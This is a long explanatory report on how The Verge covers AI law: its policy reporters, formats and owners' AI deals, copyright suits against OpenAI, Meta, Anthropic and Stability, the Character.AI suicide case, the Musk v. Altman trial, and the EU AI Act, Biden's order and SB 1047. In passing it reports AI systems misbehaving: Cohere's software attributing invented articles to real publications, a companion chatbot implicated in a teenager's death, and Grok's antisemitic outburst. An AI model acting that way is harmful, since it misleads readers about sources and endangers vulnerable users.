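# The Verge's reporting on AI regulation and lawsuits

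## The reporters, the formats and the owners' interests

The Verge is an American technology news site that launched in November 2011. Nilay Patel, a journalist who trained as a lawyer, helped start it and has edited it since 2014. It first covered gadgets and the companies that make them. It now also covers the laws, presidential orders, government investigations and court cases that affect companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That coverage grew with generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or code after training on large amounts of existing material. The first copyright suits over such software came in late 2022. By December 2026, the site's reporters had covered the European Union's AI law, a vetoed safety bill in California, executive orders from two presidents and a long fight over whether US states may regulate AI.

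Shortly before The Verge launched, Fortune (2011) reported that founders Joshua Topolsky, Jim Bankoff and Marty Moe, all formerly of AOL, hoped to build a full online media company around the site and a family of sports sites. That company became Vox Media, which agreed in June 2026 to sell The Verge.

### Who covers AI policy

The Verge's December 2025 masthead listed four people under Policy: Adi Robertson, the senior tech and policy editor; Lauren Feiner, the senior policy reporter; Hayden Field, the senior AI reporter; and Gaby Del Valle, a reporter. Robertson has worked at The Verge since its first year. Her beats include technology law, online speech, content moderation, games and virtual reality, according to *Adi Robertson*, a biographical note from Silicon Flatirons, a technology-law center at the University of Colorado. Feiner joined after five years at the business broadcaster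 CNBC and covers Congress, the agencies and the courts.

Field also came from CNBC, in June 2025. The Verge announced that she would cover the big AI companies and how regulators respond to them. At CNBC she had analyzed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into AI firms. She is listed on the policy masthead, so the same reporter who talks to OpenAI about its products may also write about the rules for the company.

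Tina Nguyen does much of the Washington reporting, though she is on the features team rather than the policy desk. The Verge hired her in early 2025 to cover the Trump administration and the technology industry's embrace of the MAGA movement. She had reported on the White House for Politico, helped found the news outlet Puck, and written a book about young activists on the American right. Her sources are therefore strongest inside the president's coalition, where the argument over federal AI rules became most heated in 2025.

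Sarah Jeong, a lawyer and journalist who writes on copyright, is the features editor. She had contributed to The Verge for years before it brought her back full time in January 2022, some months before the first generative-AI lawsuits. She and Patel, who also has legal training, both held senior editing jobs when copyright became the main legal threat to AI companies.

### How rules reach an AI company

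These reporters follow four kinds of legal event, which differ considerably in force. A statute is a law passed by Congress or by a state legislature such as California's. An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It can change what the government buys, funds, investigates or challenges in court, but it can bind a private company only where existing law gives the president or an agency that power.

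In agency action, bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, use powers they already hold to demand documents, write regulations and bring cases. In a lawsuit, a plaintiff such as a novelist, a newspaper, a bereaved family or a state attorney general asks a court to apply existing law to what a company has done. A ruling can change an industry's practice even if no legislature has voted on AI.

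Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is one of two doctrines that recur in the coverage. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can expressly override a state's AI rules by statute, and courts can also find that a state rule conflicts with a federal one. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying of copyrighted works without permission. Under the Copyright Act, courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies rely on fair use to defend copying books, articles and pictures for training. Because the test depends on the facts of each case, a win for one company does not settle the next company's case, as the rulings from 2025 onward showed.

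### Formats and the evidence behind them

The Verge publishes this news in several formats, which are not equally reliable. The most common is the short post, a paragraph or two in the site's news feed. The newsroom calls these "quickposts" and explains in *The Verge*, an entry for a 2026 Online Journalism Awards prize, that the editors rebuilt the homepage around them so that the site would work as a feed. A short post on AI policy usually points to a single source, such as another outlet's report or a court document, and is about as reliable as that source. Some short posts are first-hand, such as one on Robertson's author page, *Adi Robertson*, that identifies an old virtual-reality headset she saw and photographed at a trade show.

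A reported article about a lawsuit is normally based on the complaint or the judge's order, with comment from the parties. An article about a bill normally draws on its text and on interviews with lawmakers, companies and advocacy groups. Sometimes the source is a document that officials had not released, such as the draft executive order on state AI laws that leaked in November 2025.

The newsroom uses the name "storystreams" for running pages that collect posts and articles on one subject. The prize entry cites the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, as an example of minute-to-minute updates alongside longer analysis. The format suits a trial, where the evidence comes out in pieces, but is less useful to a reader who arrives at a single item, because a later filing may already have made it out of date.

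The podcasts rely mostly on conversation. On *Decoder*, Patel interviews executives and policymakers, and since 2024 reporters and outside experts have explained a subject in the news in a second weekly episode. Interviews are better evidence of what a company is willing to defend in public than of what it does. The show's production staff has also included someone with policy knowledge, senior producer Kate Cox, a former technology-policy reporter. She left in late 2026, according to Talking Biz News' *The Verge's Cox is departing*.

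*Regulator*, Nguyen's subscriber newsletter about technology companies and Washington, relies more on private conversations than the other formats do. It can explain why a bill has stalled before any public document does, but it is also the hardest format for an outsider to check.

Under The Verge's *Ethics Statement*, as it stood in April 2025, everyone speaks "on the record" by default, and company spokespeople and officials should expect to do so in almost every case. A spokesperson who wants to speak without being named has to ask first, and the reporter has to agree. Reporters can't describe a spokesperson speaking in an official capacity as "a source familiar", a phrase that can pass off a company's position as inside information. These rules limit who can be behind an anonymous claim, but they don't let a reader verify it. The subjects of stories can't approve questions or read drafts.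 Corrections go into the story with a notice, and later developments go at the bottom with the time of the change.

### What the paywall leaves open

In December 2024 The Verge began charging for part of its site. *The Verge raises a partial paywall* (Tani, 2024) reported that a subscription would cost $7 a month or $50 a year, and that the homepage and shorter news stories would stay free. Original reporting, reviews and features went behind what the announcement, quoted by Gruber (2024), called a "dynamic metered paywall". Only people who read a lot would have to pay, and the editors expected many readers never to reach the limit.

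A year later, *The Verge subscription turns one* (Patel, 2025) announced wider free access. The news feed and a daily newsletter would remain free, and the homepage would offer three full stories a day at no charge. Everything else on the site stayed metered, and the *Regulator* newsletter remained for subscribers only.

The free coverage of AI policy is therefore, on the whole, the least detailed. Anyone can read a short post announcing that a judge has ruled, but the article explaining the ruling counts against the meter unless it is among the day's three. Only paying subscribers get Nguyen's account of who lobbied for what. An occasional reader can still read most articles one at a time, but a student or legislator's aide following one bill through a dozen of them probably needs a subscription.

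*As AI search shifts referrals, publishers revisit registration walls* (Guaglione, 2026) reported that The Verge planned to further tighten access with a test in October 2026, in which some visitors would have to create an account to read anything on the site. The Verge was considering whether to choose these visitors at random or by where they came from, such as a particular referral source. People who follow a link to a single story are the most likely to notice.

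Patel has defended the subscription partly as a way to protect the reporting. He told Tani that The Verge needs to cover the large platforms without depending on their traffic or on sponsored content, and summed up the offer as "we sell our ethics policy." That gives the newsroom a commercial reason to be careful about conflicts of interest. The conflicts that affect its AI coverage, though, come mainly from the companies that own The Verge.

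### The owners' dealings with AI companies

In May 2024 Vox Media announced an agreement that let OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, use Vox Media's journalism, including The Verge's, in OpenAI's products. In return, Vox Media got access to OpenAI's technology for its own products. The companies did not publish the price. The union that represents Vox Media's journalists objected that management had not consulted them.

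In February 2025 Vox Media joined more than a dozen publishers, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and The Guardian, in suing Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. The publishers accused Cohere of copying their articles to train its models and of reproducing or closely summarizing them for users. They also made a trademark claim, alleging that Cohere's software had attributed invented articles to real publications. Cohere called the suit frivolous. The Verge itself reported on the case.

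The Verge's owner can license to one AI company and sue another without much contradiction, because both actions rest on the premise that AI companies need a publisher's permission. If courts held that training on news articles is always fair use, the claim against Cohere would be much weaker and the next license would probably sell for less. The owner has therefore had an interest in authors and publishers winning copyright cases, but also a business relationship with one of the most frequent defendants. It has no comparable stake in whether California may require safety reports from AI developers.

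The ownership changed in 2026. In May, Lupa Systems (2026), James Murdoch's holding company, agreed to buy New York Magazine, the website Vox and the podcast network, and to run them under the name Vox Media. The purchase did not include The Verge. Patel met with investors to look for a sympathetic buyer, according to Oliver Darcy's reporting, relayed by Talking Biz News. In June, Penske Media, the publisher of *Variety*, *Rolling Stone* and *Billboard*, announced a deal for The Verge and several other brands. TheWrap's *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch* noted that the price is not public.

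It is less clear whether the sale has closed. TheWrap wrote that Penske "has acquired" the brands, but Penske Media's press release said "agreed to acquire". In October, Guaglione (2026), in *The Verge switches up its audience team to prepare for Google Zero*, still described the site as owned by Vox Media. The release left out who would hold the OpenAI license and the Cohere claim for The Verge's articles. It did assign Penske one related asset, the advertising-data platform Forte, which Vox Media had planned to improve with OpenAI's technology.

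Penske had sued Google in September 2025 over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, arguing that Google used its power in search to make publishers supply the material for them. The suit was an antitrust case and did not concern fair use. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed it on September 30, 2026, together with a similar suit by the education company Chegg (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). His main reason was that the publishers had shown only that they expected traffic in exchange for free content, and "an expectation is not an agreement" (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*).

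The Verge's interest in that question predates the sale. Patel coined the phrase "Google Zero" for the point at which Google stops sending readers to other websites, and by 2026 the site had reorganized its audience team to prepare for it. Penske was Vox Media's largest shareholder even before the deal. In the ethics statement, the editors promised to remind readers of the company's ties to major investors when writing directly about those investors' business, a promise that covers stories about Penske's suit.

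The investors named in the statement include NBCUniversal, whose film studio sued the image-generation company Midjourney in June 2025, and Khosla Ventures, an early backer of OpenAI. The investor rule clearly covers stories about the Midjourney lawsuit. It applies less clearly to a routine story about OpenAI, which is not directly about Khosla's business. Under the Penske deal, Vox Media's existing shareholders keep a minority stake in the new parent company, so such ties may continue after the sale.

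The statement had no rule on AI licensing. Its section on partnerships covered content made jointly with a partner, and its conflict rules covered individual staff, who may not own shares in technology companies or take paid work from companies they are likely to cover. Neither covered an agreement in which the parent company sells the newsroom's archive to a company that the newsroom covers. In practice, The Verge has disclosed in stories about OpenAI that Vox Media has a technology and content deal with the company. Because the price is undisclosed, readers cannot tell how much money is at stake.

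## Reporting on the courts, 2022 to 2026

In November 2022 programmers sued Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and OpenAI over Copilot, a code-writing tool trained on code from the web. They later dropped OpenAI and continued against the other two, according to a short post on The Verge's *Copyright* page. Their lawyers, Matthew Butterick and the Joseph Saveri Law Firm, soon made a similar argument against the makers of image generators.

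### The image generators

Three visual artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in federal court in California on January 13, 2023, according to the Center for Art Law. The artists said the companies had infringed the rights of "millions of artists" by training on five billion images from the web without consent. James Vincent wrote in The Verge's *AI art tools Stable Diffusion and Midjourney targeted with copyright lawsuit* that the industry usually defends such training as fair use, and that the courts would have to settle the question.

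Vincent also disputed the complaint's claim that the models store compressed copies of training images and recombine them like a collage. He wrote that they store only mathematical representations of patterns in the images, not the images themselves. The correction was useful but too absolute. About two weeks later, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers showed that Stable Diffusion, Stability's model, could regenerate about a hundred of its training images almost exactly, mostly pictures that appeared many times in the data. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the artists pursue their claim that the model itself contains copies of their work, and left fair use for a later stage.

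Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, announced legal action against Stability in London four days after the artists sued. Vincent interviewed Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, for The Verge's *Getty Images is suing the creators of AI art tool Stable Diffusion*. Peters said Getty had sent a "letter before action", the formal warning that comes before a British lawsuit. In February Getty also sued in Delaware, alleging that Stability had used more than 12 million of its photographs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Getty Images Sues Stability AI Over Art Generator IP Violations* (2023). Getty moved the American case to California in 2025.

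The High Court ruled in the British case on November 4, 2025, but did not decide Getty's main copyright claims. Getty had abandoned them during the trial, partly because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *UK High Court Issues Landmark Ruling in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the court rejected the remaining copyright claim, which treated the finished model as an infringing copy, and upheld some trademark claims.

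Getty Images (2025) called the trademark finding "a significant win for intellectual property owners." The Verge's Robert Hart (2025), in *Stability AI’s legal win over Getty leaves copyright law in limbo*, reported that Stability had largely won and that the case had "landed with a thud", setting no clear precedent on whether AI training needs permission. Hart's reading is closer to the judgment. In November 2026 Getty took the lost copyright claim to the Court of Appeal. Pinsent Masons, in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, wrote that the appeal cannot settle every British question about AI and copyright either.

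### Sarah Silverman's suits

The comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Christopher Golden and Richard Kadrey sued OpenAI and Meta in July 2023, accusing both companies of training on books from "shadow libraries", websites that distribute pirated copies. Aistrop's *The Generative AI Battle Continues* lists six claims in the OpenAI complaint, including copyright infringement, negligence and unjust enrichment. Part of the evidence was that ChatGPT could summarize Silverman's book in detail. This suggested that the training data included the book or a good deal of writing about it, but a summary is not normally an infringing copy.

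The Verge emphasized how unsettled the law was, writing that the suits were "challenging the very limits of copyright" and could take years to resolve. Semafor highlighted the story for its readers. Adi Robertson also discussed the suits on *Here & Now*, a public-radio program from WBUR (2023).

A judge dismissed most of the secondary claims against OpenAI in February 2024, leaving direct copyright infringement. The case later joined other suits against the company before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The Meta case was decided first. Cases of Note's *Federal judge sides with Meta in lawsuit over training AI models* (2025) reported that Silverman was among 13 authors who lost to Meta in June 2025.

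### Two rulings in one week

Judge William Alsup ruled in the case against Anthropic on June 23, 2025, and Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in the case against Meta two days later. Both sit in the Northern District of California, and both found that training on the authors' books was fair use. They applied the same four factors but disagreed about the fourth, the effect on the market for the books.

| Fair-use factor | Anthropic (Alsup) | Meta (Chhabria) |
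|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Training was highly transformative; keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not | Training was highly transformative, although Meta had downloaded pirated copies |
| Nature of the work | Weighed against fair use, because the books were expressive | Weighed against fair use, for the same reason |
| Amount copied | Whole books, but reasonable for training | Whole books, but reasonable for training |
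| Effect on the market | Training caused no harm that copyright law recognizes; pirated library copies displaced sales | Could have decided the case, but the authors brought too little evidence |

A use is transformative when it gives a work a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Alsup found that a model that learns from books to write something different easily met that test. He treated Anthropic's other copying separately. The company had bought print books, cut them up and scanned them, which he allowed because each scan replaced a paper copy. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books to keep in a central library. He refused to excuse those downloads and ordered a trial on them.

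Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was transformative but worried far more about what a trained model could do to the market for books. A model can produce huge numbers of romance novels or biographies that compete with human authors' work, even if it never repeats a sentence from that work. Alsup had compared this complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because teaching doesn't enable one person to produce competing works on that scale. He expected such "market dilution" to defeat fair use in many cases.

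The 13 authors, however, had mainly argued that Meta's Llama models could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licensing fees for training. Chhabria rejected both arguments. He wrote that because Meta's use was so transformative, the authors "needed to win decisively on the fourth factor" (quoted in Sookman, 2025), but they had barely tried to prove dilution.

The Verge's Jay Peters put the limits of Meta's win in his headline, *Meta’s AI copyright win comes with a warning about fair use*. He also quoted the judge's explanation that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and his refusal to declare Meta's training lawful in general. The story was weaker on Anthropic because it described Alsup's decision as approving training on legally purchased books and left out the trial over the pirated ones. Alsup's approval of training was broader than Peters described.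 Debevoise's *Anthropic and Meta Decisions on Fair Use* (2025) noted that the judges found training fair even when the books came from piracy sites.

Robertson discussed both rulings that week on *The Vergecast*, the site's general technology podcast. The Verge's *What Meta and Anthropic really won in court* stated in its introduction, "In both cases, the tech companies won. Sort of." The episode covered the difference between buying and pirating books, and the plaintiffs' failure to make the right arguments. The summary also described both judges as apparently "desperate for someone to come in and do better."

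That last description fits Chhabria, who nearly wrote out the argument he wanted to hear. It doesn't really fit Alsup, who considered the dilution argument and dismissed it. Anthropic's win was narrow because of how the company had acquired its books. The two judges also agreed, to publishers' disadvantage, that a copyright owner can't defeat fair use by pointing to lost fees for training licenses, according to Wakefield, Hayes and colleagues in *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*. The companies therefore won more on licensing than "sort of" suggests.

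Later events mostly support Robertson. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books, instead of facing a jury over the pirated library. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, dates the settlement to July 2026, but the parties announced it in September 2025. The payment was for past piracy and did not license future training. The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's view of training, so his ruling remains one trial judge's opinion, which other judges don't have to follow.

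The first American appeals ruling on AI training and fair use went against the developer. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' win over Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the judges stressed this was not a generative-AI case, but that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

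Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) treated the decision as a warning to the whole industry in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, which favors broad fair use and has backed OpenAI in court, argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges had protected wording they should have left free. It focused on merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. The comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect because Ross wanted to compete directly with the owner of the headnotes, while a general chatbot competes with some of its sources but not others.

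### The New York Times against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023. It accused them of "copying and using millions" of its articles to build products that now compete with it, and it asked for billions of dollars in damages. OpenAI responded that training is fair use. In a February 2024 motion, it also argued that the Times had made ChatGPT repeat articles by manipulating prompts in ways ordinary users do not.

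The Verge often focused on the suit's mechanics and cost. In one short post, Robertson relayed a Wired reporter's account of a hearing in what she called a "very expensive lawsuit", where everyone seemed confused. In another, she highlighted an internal Times chat from a Microsoft filing. The chat suggested that in 2023 the paper had built its own equivalent of ChatGPT and told developers not to use ChatGPT itself. Elizabeth Lopatto, another Verge writer, asked in an article why OpenAI was paying publishers if it had already taken their work, a question that also applies to Vox Media's deal with the company.

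In November 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024) reported that lawyers for the Times and other newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on machines the company provided, and that OpenAI engineers then erased some of their results. The article called this "a stunning misstep". It added that the Times had already spent more than $1 million on the case and that The Verge's parent company was among the publishers with an OpenAI deal.

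The story's account came from the newspapers' court filing. OpenAI gave the judge its own version on November 22, a day after the story appeared. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the Times had asked for a change to one machine, that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that no data was lost. OpenAI is as partisan a source as the newspapers. But the story used the word "misstep", which assigned the blame before OpenAI had replied to the court, and its opening sentence changed the headline's "potential evidence" to "critical evidence".

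By 2026 the case had become the main test of whether companies may train AI on journalism. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July the Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organizations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of withholding evidence. In August Stein dismissed some of the Times's claims. By September the parties were asking him for summary judgment, a decision without a trial.

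Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that the Times wants Stein to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, whose precedents bind him, instead of the California rulings. OpenAI relies on both California rulings and argues that the Ross decision is different. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000. That rate supports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT rarely replaces an article, but it doesn't rebut the complaint that copying millions of articles for training was itself unlawful.

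How OpenAI obtained the articles may matter too, as it did for Anthropic. Davies and Guaglione (2026) write in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* that newly unsealed material about paywalls could strengthen the publishers' case and their position in licensing talks. OpenAI denies bypassing any paywall.

A separate dispute concerns what ChatGPT does after training, when it fetches current web pages to answer a question. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that this is not fair use and that they never gave an implied license for it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that the training was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched pages probably was not. Stein had not ruled by November 2, 2026, when Rijo reviewed the filings in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs,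 US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The publishers were then asserting rights in 10.8 million works.

### The Justice Department takes a side

On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department backed OpenAI in the New York Times' copyright case by filing a statement of interest, which gives the government's view on a case to which it is not a party. The department argued that training language models on copyrighted works is generally fair use and that the benefits "far outweigh any competitive harm" (Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, Associated Press). It also cited national security and warned that mandatory paid licensing would put American AI companies at a disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). The Times replied that the administration was "siding with a handful of trillion-dollar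 AI companies" against creators.

According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), the filing appeared to be the government's first intervention in the copyright cases over AI training, and Stein is free to disregard it. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the filing surprised key agencies, so it may not reflect a settled view across the administration.

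Its main legal argument is that courts should judge training separately from the model's output. The law professor Matthew Sag, who has filed a brief on OpenAI's side, wrote in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the department had mostly got the law right. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told clients that the approach would significantly narrow claims about training. Under this approach, a publisher could still sue over an answer that reproduced its article, but would find it much harder to charge for the copying done to train the model.

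Web searches turn up no Verge story on the filing, though they could easily miss a short post. There was plenty of other news at the time. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gave the filing a single clause in its summary of a month dominated by arguments over slowing AI development.

### The Character.AI case

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself that February after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots, which imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. She argued that the company had released a dangerously designed product to children and failed to warn parents. She also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

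The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 she let most of it proceed, including claims about defects in the app's design. She said she was not prepared to treat the output as speech "at this stage", but she did not decide that it is unprotected or find that the app caused the boy's death. Robertson's report that month put the speech question in its headline, which was sensible because a ruling for the companies on speech might have blocked many later suits over chatbots.

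Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury considered either question. But the case had already shown other plaintiffs that a product-liability claim over a chatbot could survive a motion to dismiss, four months before the FTC began its study of companion chatbots.

### Live reporting from *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman went before a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk, an early donor, said OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity into a business for private gain. OpenAI replied that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit arm and was now running a competitor, xAI. The Verge covered the trial in short posts from the courtroom, and Robertson and Hayden Field kept a running collection of the evidence, including emails from 2015.

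This format suits cross-examination because the reporter can explain the purpose of the questions, which a transcript would not do. In Robertson's posts, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, returned several times to whether Musk had read the terms for the for-profit arm. Musk said he "did not read the fine print". Savitt then asked whether a lawyer had set conditions for Musk's donations, and Musk said no. Robertson explained that the apparent purpose was to show that Musk had no clear terms he could accuse OpenAI of breaking.

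Stuart Russell's testimony is a better test because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers restricted what he could say. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was Musk's expert witness on AI. Musk's lawyer had 30 minutes for direct examination on May 4. Russell began with benefits such as medical technology and self-driving cars, then moved to risks, including discrimination and chatbots that reinforce delusions. When he predicted that AI would take jobs on a large scale, OpenAI's side objected that he was speculating, and the judge asked Musk's lawyer to move on. The lawyer immediately asked about jobs again, and the judge sustained another objection.

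Russell then turned to cyberattacks and mentioned Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. OpenAI's side got the remark struck from the record as outside the scope of his testimony. Robertson noted that by then, 20 of the 30 minutes had gone to "a generic overview of AI risks" that had little to do with OpenAI.

The posts show that a leading scientist warned the jury about AI, but that the judge wanted to hear little of the warning and jurors had to disregard part of it. They also show a tactical problem for Musk, whose lawyers were using up their expert's time on dangers common to the whole industry. A summary written that evening would probably have mentioned only the warning.

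The posts leave out much of the legal background. Robertson mentioned "some limits" the judge had placed on arguments about AI risk, but not what they were or why she had set them, so a reader of that post could not tell whether the objections enforced an earlier order or were routine. The posts also don't explain what Russell had put in his written report, how his views bore on Musk's legal claims, or what the jurors thought of him.

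The pace can also lead to headlines that the evidence doesn't yet support. One post about Musk's cross-examination began "Mechahitler might be a bad look for the AI safety defender", a reference to the name xAI's chatbot Grok had given itself in an antisemitic outburst in 2025. Below the headline, Robertson wrote that Savitt had only begun to hint at the issue.

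## The EU AI Act, Biden's executive order and SB 1047, 2023 to 2024

The plaintiffs in these lawsuits mostly relied on laws older than generative AI, but in 2023 and 2024 governments tried to write rules for the technology itself. The European Union passed the AI Act, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, and California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The Verge's AI and news writers did much of its reporting on these efforts. Emilia David, then its AI reporter, covered Biden's order, the aftermath of the European deal and the earliest California proposals.

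### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* describes its four levels of risk. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses, such as recruitment, lending and diagnosing disease, require rigorous testing and human supervision. Chatbots fall under lighter transparency rules, and the Act imposes no duties on spam filters or video games. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, with stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risks".

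Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act in December 2023, after three days of talks. The Verge's *EU reaches provisional agreement on AI Act, paving way for landmark law* (2023) listed the provisions in nearly the reverse of the Act's order. It began with the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers would have to assess risks, run adversarial tests and report incidents. It then described the duty to summarize training data and noted that OpenAI had so far refused to do this. It ended with the right to complain about AI systems, the fines and the banned uses.

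This order made sense for readers who knew AI mainly through ChatGPT, and the rules for such models had been among the hardest to negotiate. But the story mentioned the high-risk category, which affects employers, banks and hospitals, only when describing people's right to an explanation of a decision. The story drew mostly on a press release and acknowledged how little the release explained.

A longer analysis by David, which survives in AIPressRoom's repost, *The EU AI Act passed*, focused on how little would change soon. She consulted two academics, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, and executives from GitHub, OneTrust and Credo AI. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, told her that the transparency rules were "not really going to change the behavior of companies around data." David also reported that France, Germany and Italy had lobbied to weaken the rules for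 general-purpose models. She didn't quote any European officials or lawmakers, or anyone from a group representing the people the Act is meant to protect.

Some details in David's reporting have not held up. She wrote that the Act's fines would not apply to smaller companies further down the supply chain, but the Council describes proportional fines for small firms and start-ups. She also wrote that the Act would not cover existing models retroactively, but the final text gives developers of general-purpose models already on the market until August 2027 to comply.

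The coverage also blurred several legal steps. The Verge's short post *The EU has officially adopted its sweeping AI law* announced the European Parliament's vote in March 2024, but the Council, which represents the member states, did not formally adopt the Act until May 21. The post said that the rules for general-purpose models would apply 12 months after the law came into force, but did not mention that the bans would apply after six. The December news story had said the law was expected to come into force in 2025 at the earliest. It came into force on August 1, 2024, although the bans did not apply until the following February.

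David's headline had ended "now comes the waiting", and that proved right. In 2026 the EU delayed the high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply on August 2 of that year. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the new deadlines as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. According to the preamble of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules were delayed because technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

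The delay did not affect the general-purpose rules that The Verge had put first, which have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and request access to their models, but by the end of that month it had not pursued any company for misconduct, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). The EU has also amended the law to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

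### Biden's order

Biden signed his executive order on October 30, 2023. David's report for The Verge, *Biden releases AI executive order directing agencies to develop safety guidelines* (2023), described it as a set of rules for generative AI and listed its eight goals, which included safety standards, privacy and support for workers. The report then outlined the work assigned to federal agencies, beginning with standards to stop people from using AI to engineer dangerous biological materials.

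Biden's executive order covered more than generative AI. Its definition of AI, quoted in Lawfare's guide to the order, covered any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for goals that people set. That includes credit scoring and medical software.

Most of the order gave agencies tasks, with deadlines ranging from 90 days to a year. Its strongest demand on companies was a reporting duty. Developers of AI that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health had to notify the government and share their safety test results, according to the law firm Kramer Levin. Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that California's legislators later borrowed.

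The Verge's headline and opening emphasized guidelines instead of this duty. That fairly described most of the document, but it left the part with the most legal force for further down the article. In its subheading, The Verge gave useful context by noting that the order followed a series of non-binding agreements with AI companies. Experts disagreed about how far the order had moved beyond such agreements. Gizmodo reported that many were cautiously optimistic, while others complained that the government still depended too much on the companies' goodwill.

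In her December analysis of the AI Act, David called Biden's executive order the biggest American move on AI so far. The order lasted less than fifteen months before President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need a vote in Congress to revoke it.

### What SB 1047 required

States had been passing narrower AI laws while Congress did little. Utah required companies to disclose when consumers were dealing with generative AI, and Colorado required developers and users of high-risk systems to prevent discrimination. None of these laws was as controversial as SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

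State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047. Its co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to adapt. It covered any developer that did business in California, wherever it was based.

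SB 1047 would mainly have required developers to be able to shut a model down quickly and completely, protect it against "unsafe post-training modifications", such as someone removing its safeguards, and maintain a testing procedure to judge whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm". The bill defined that term narrowly, with examples such as a chemical or biological weapon that causes mass casualties, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million in damage. It would also have protected whistleblowers and let the state attorney general sue.

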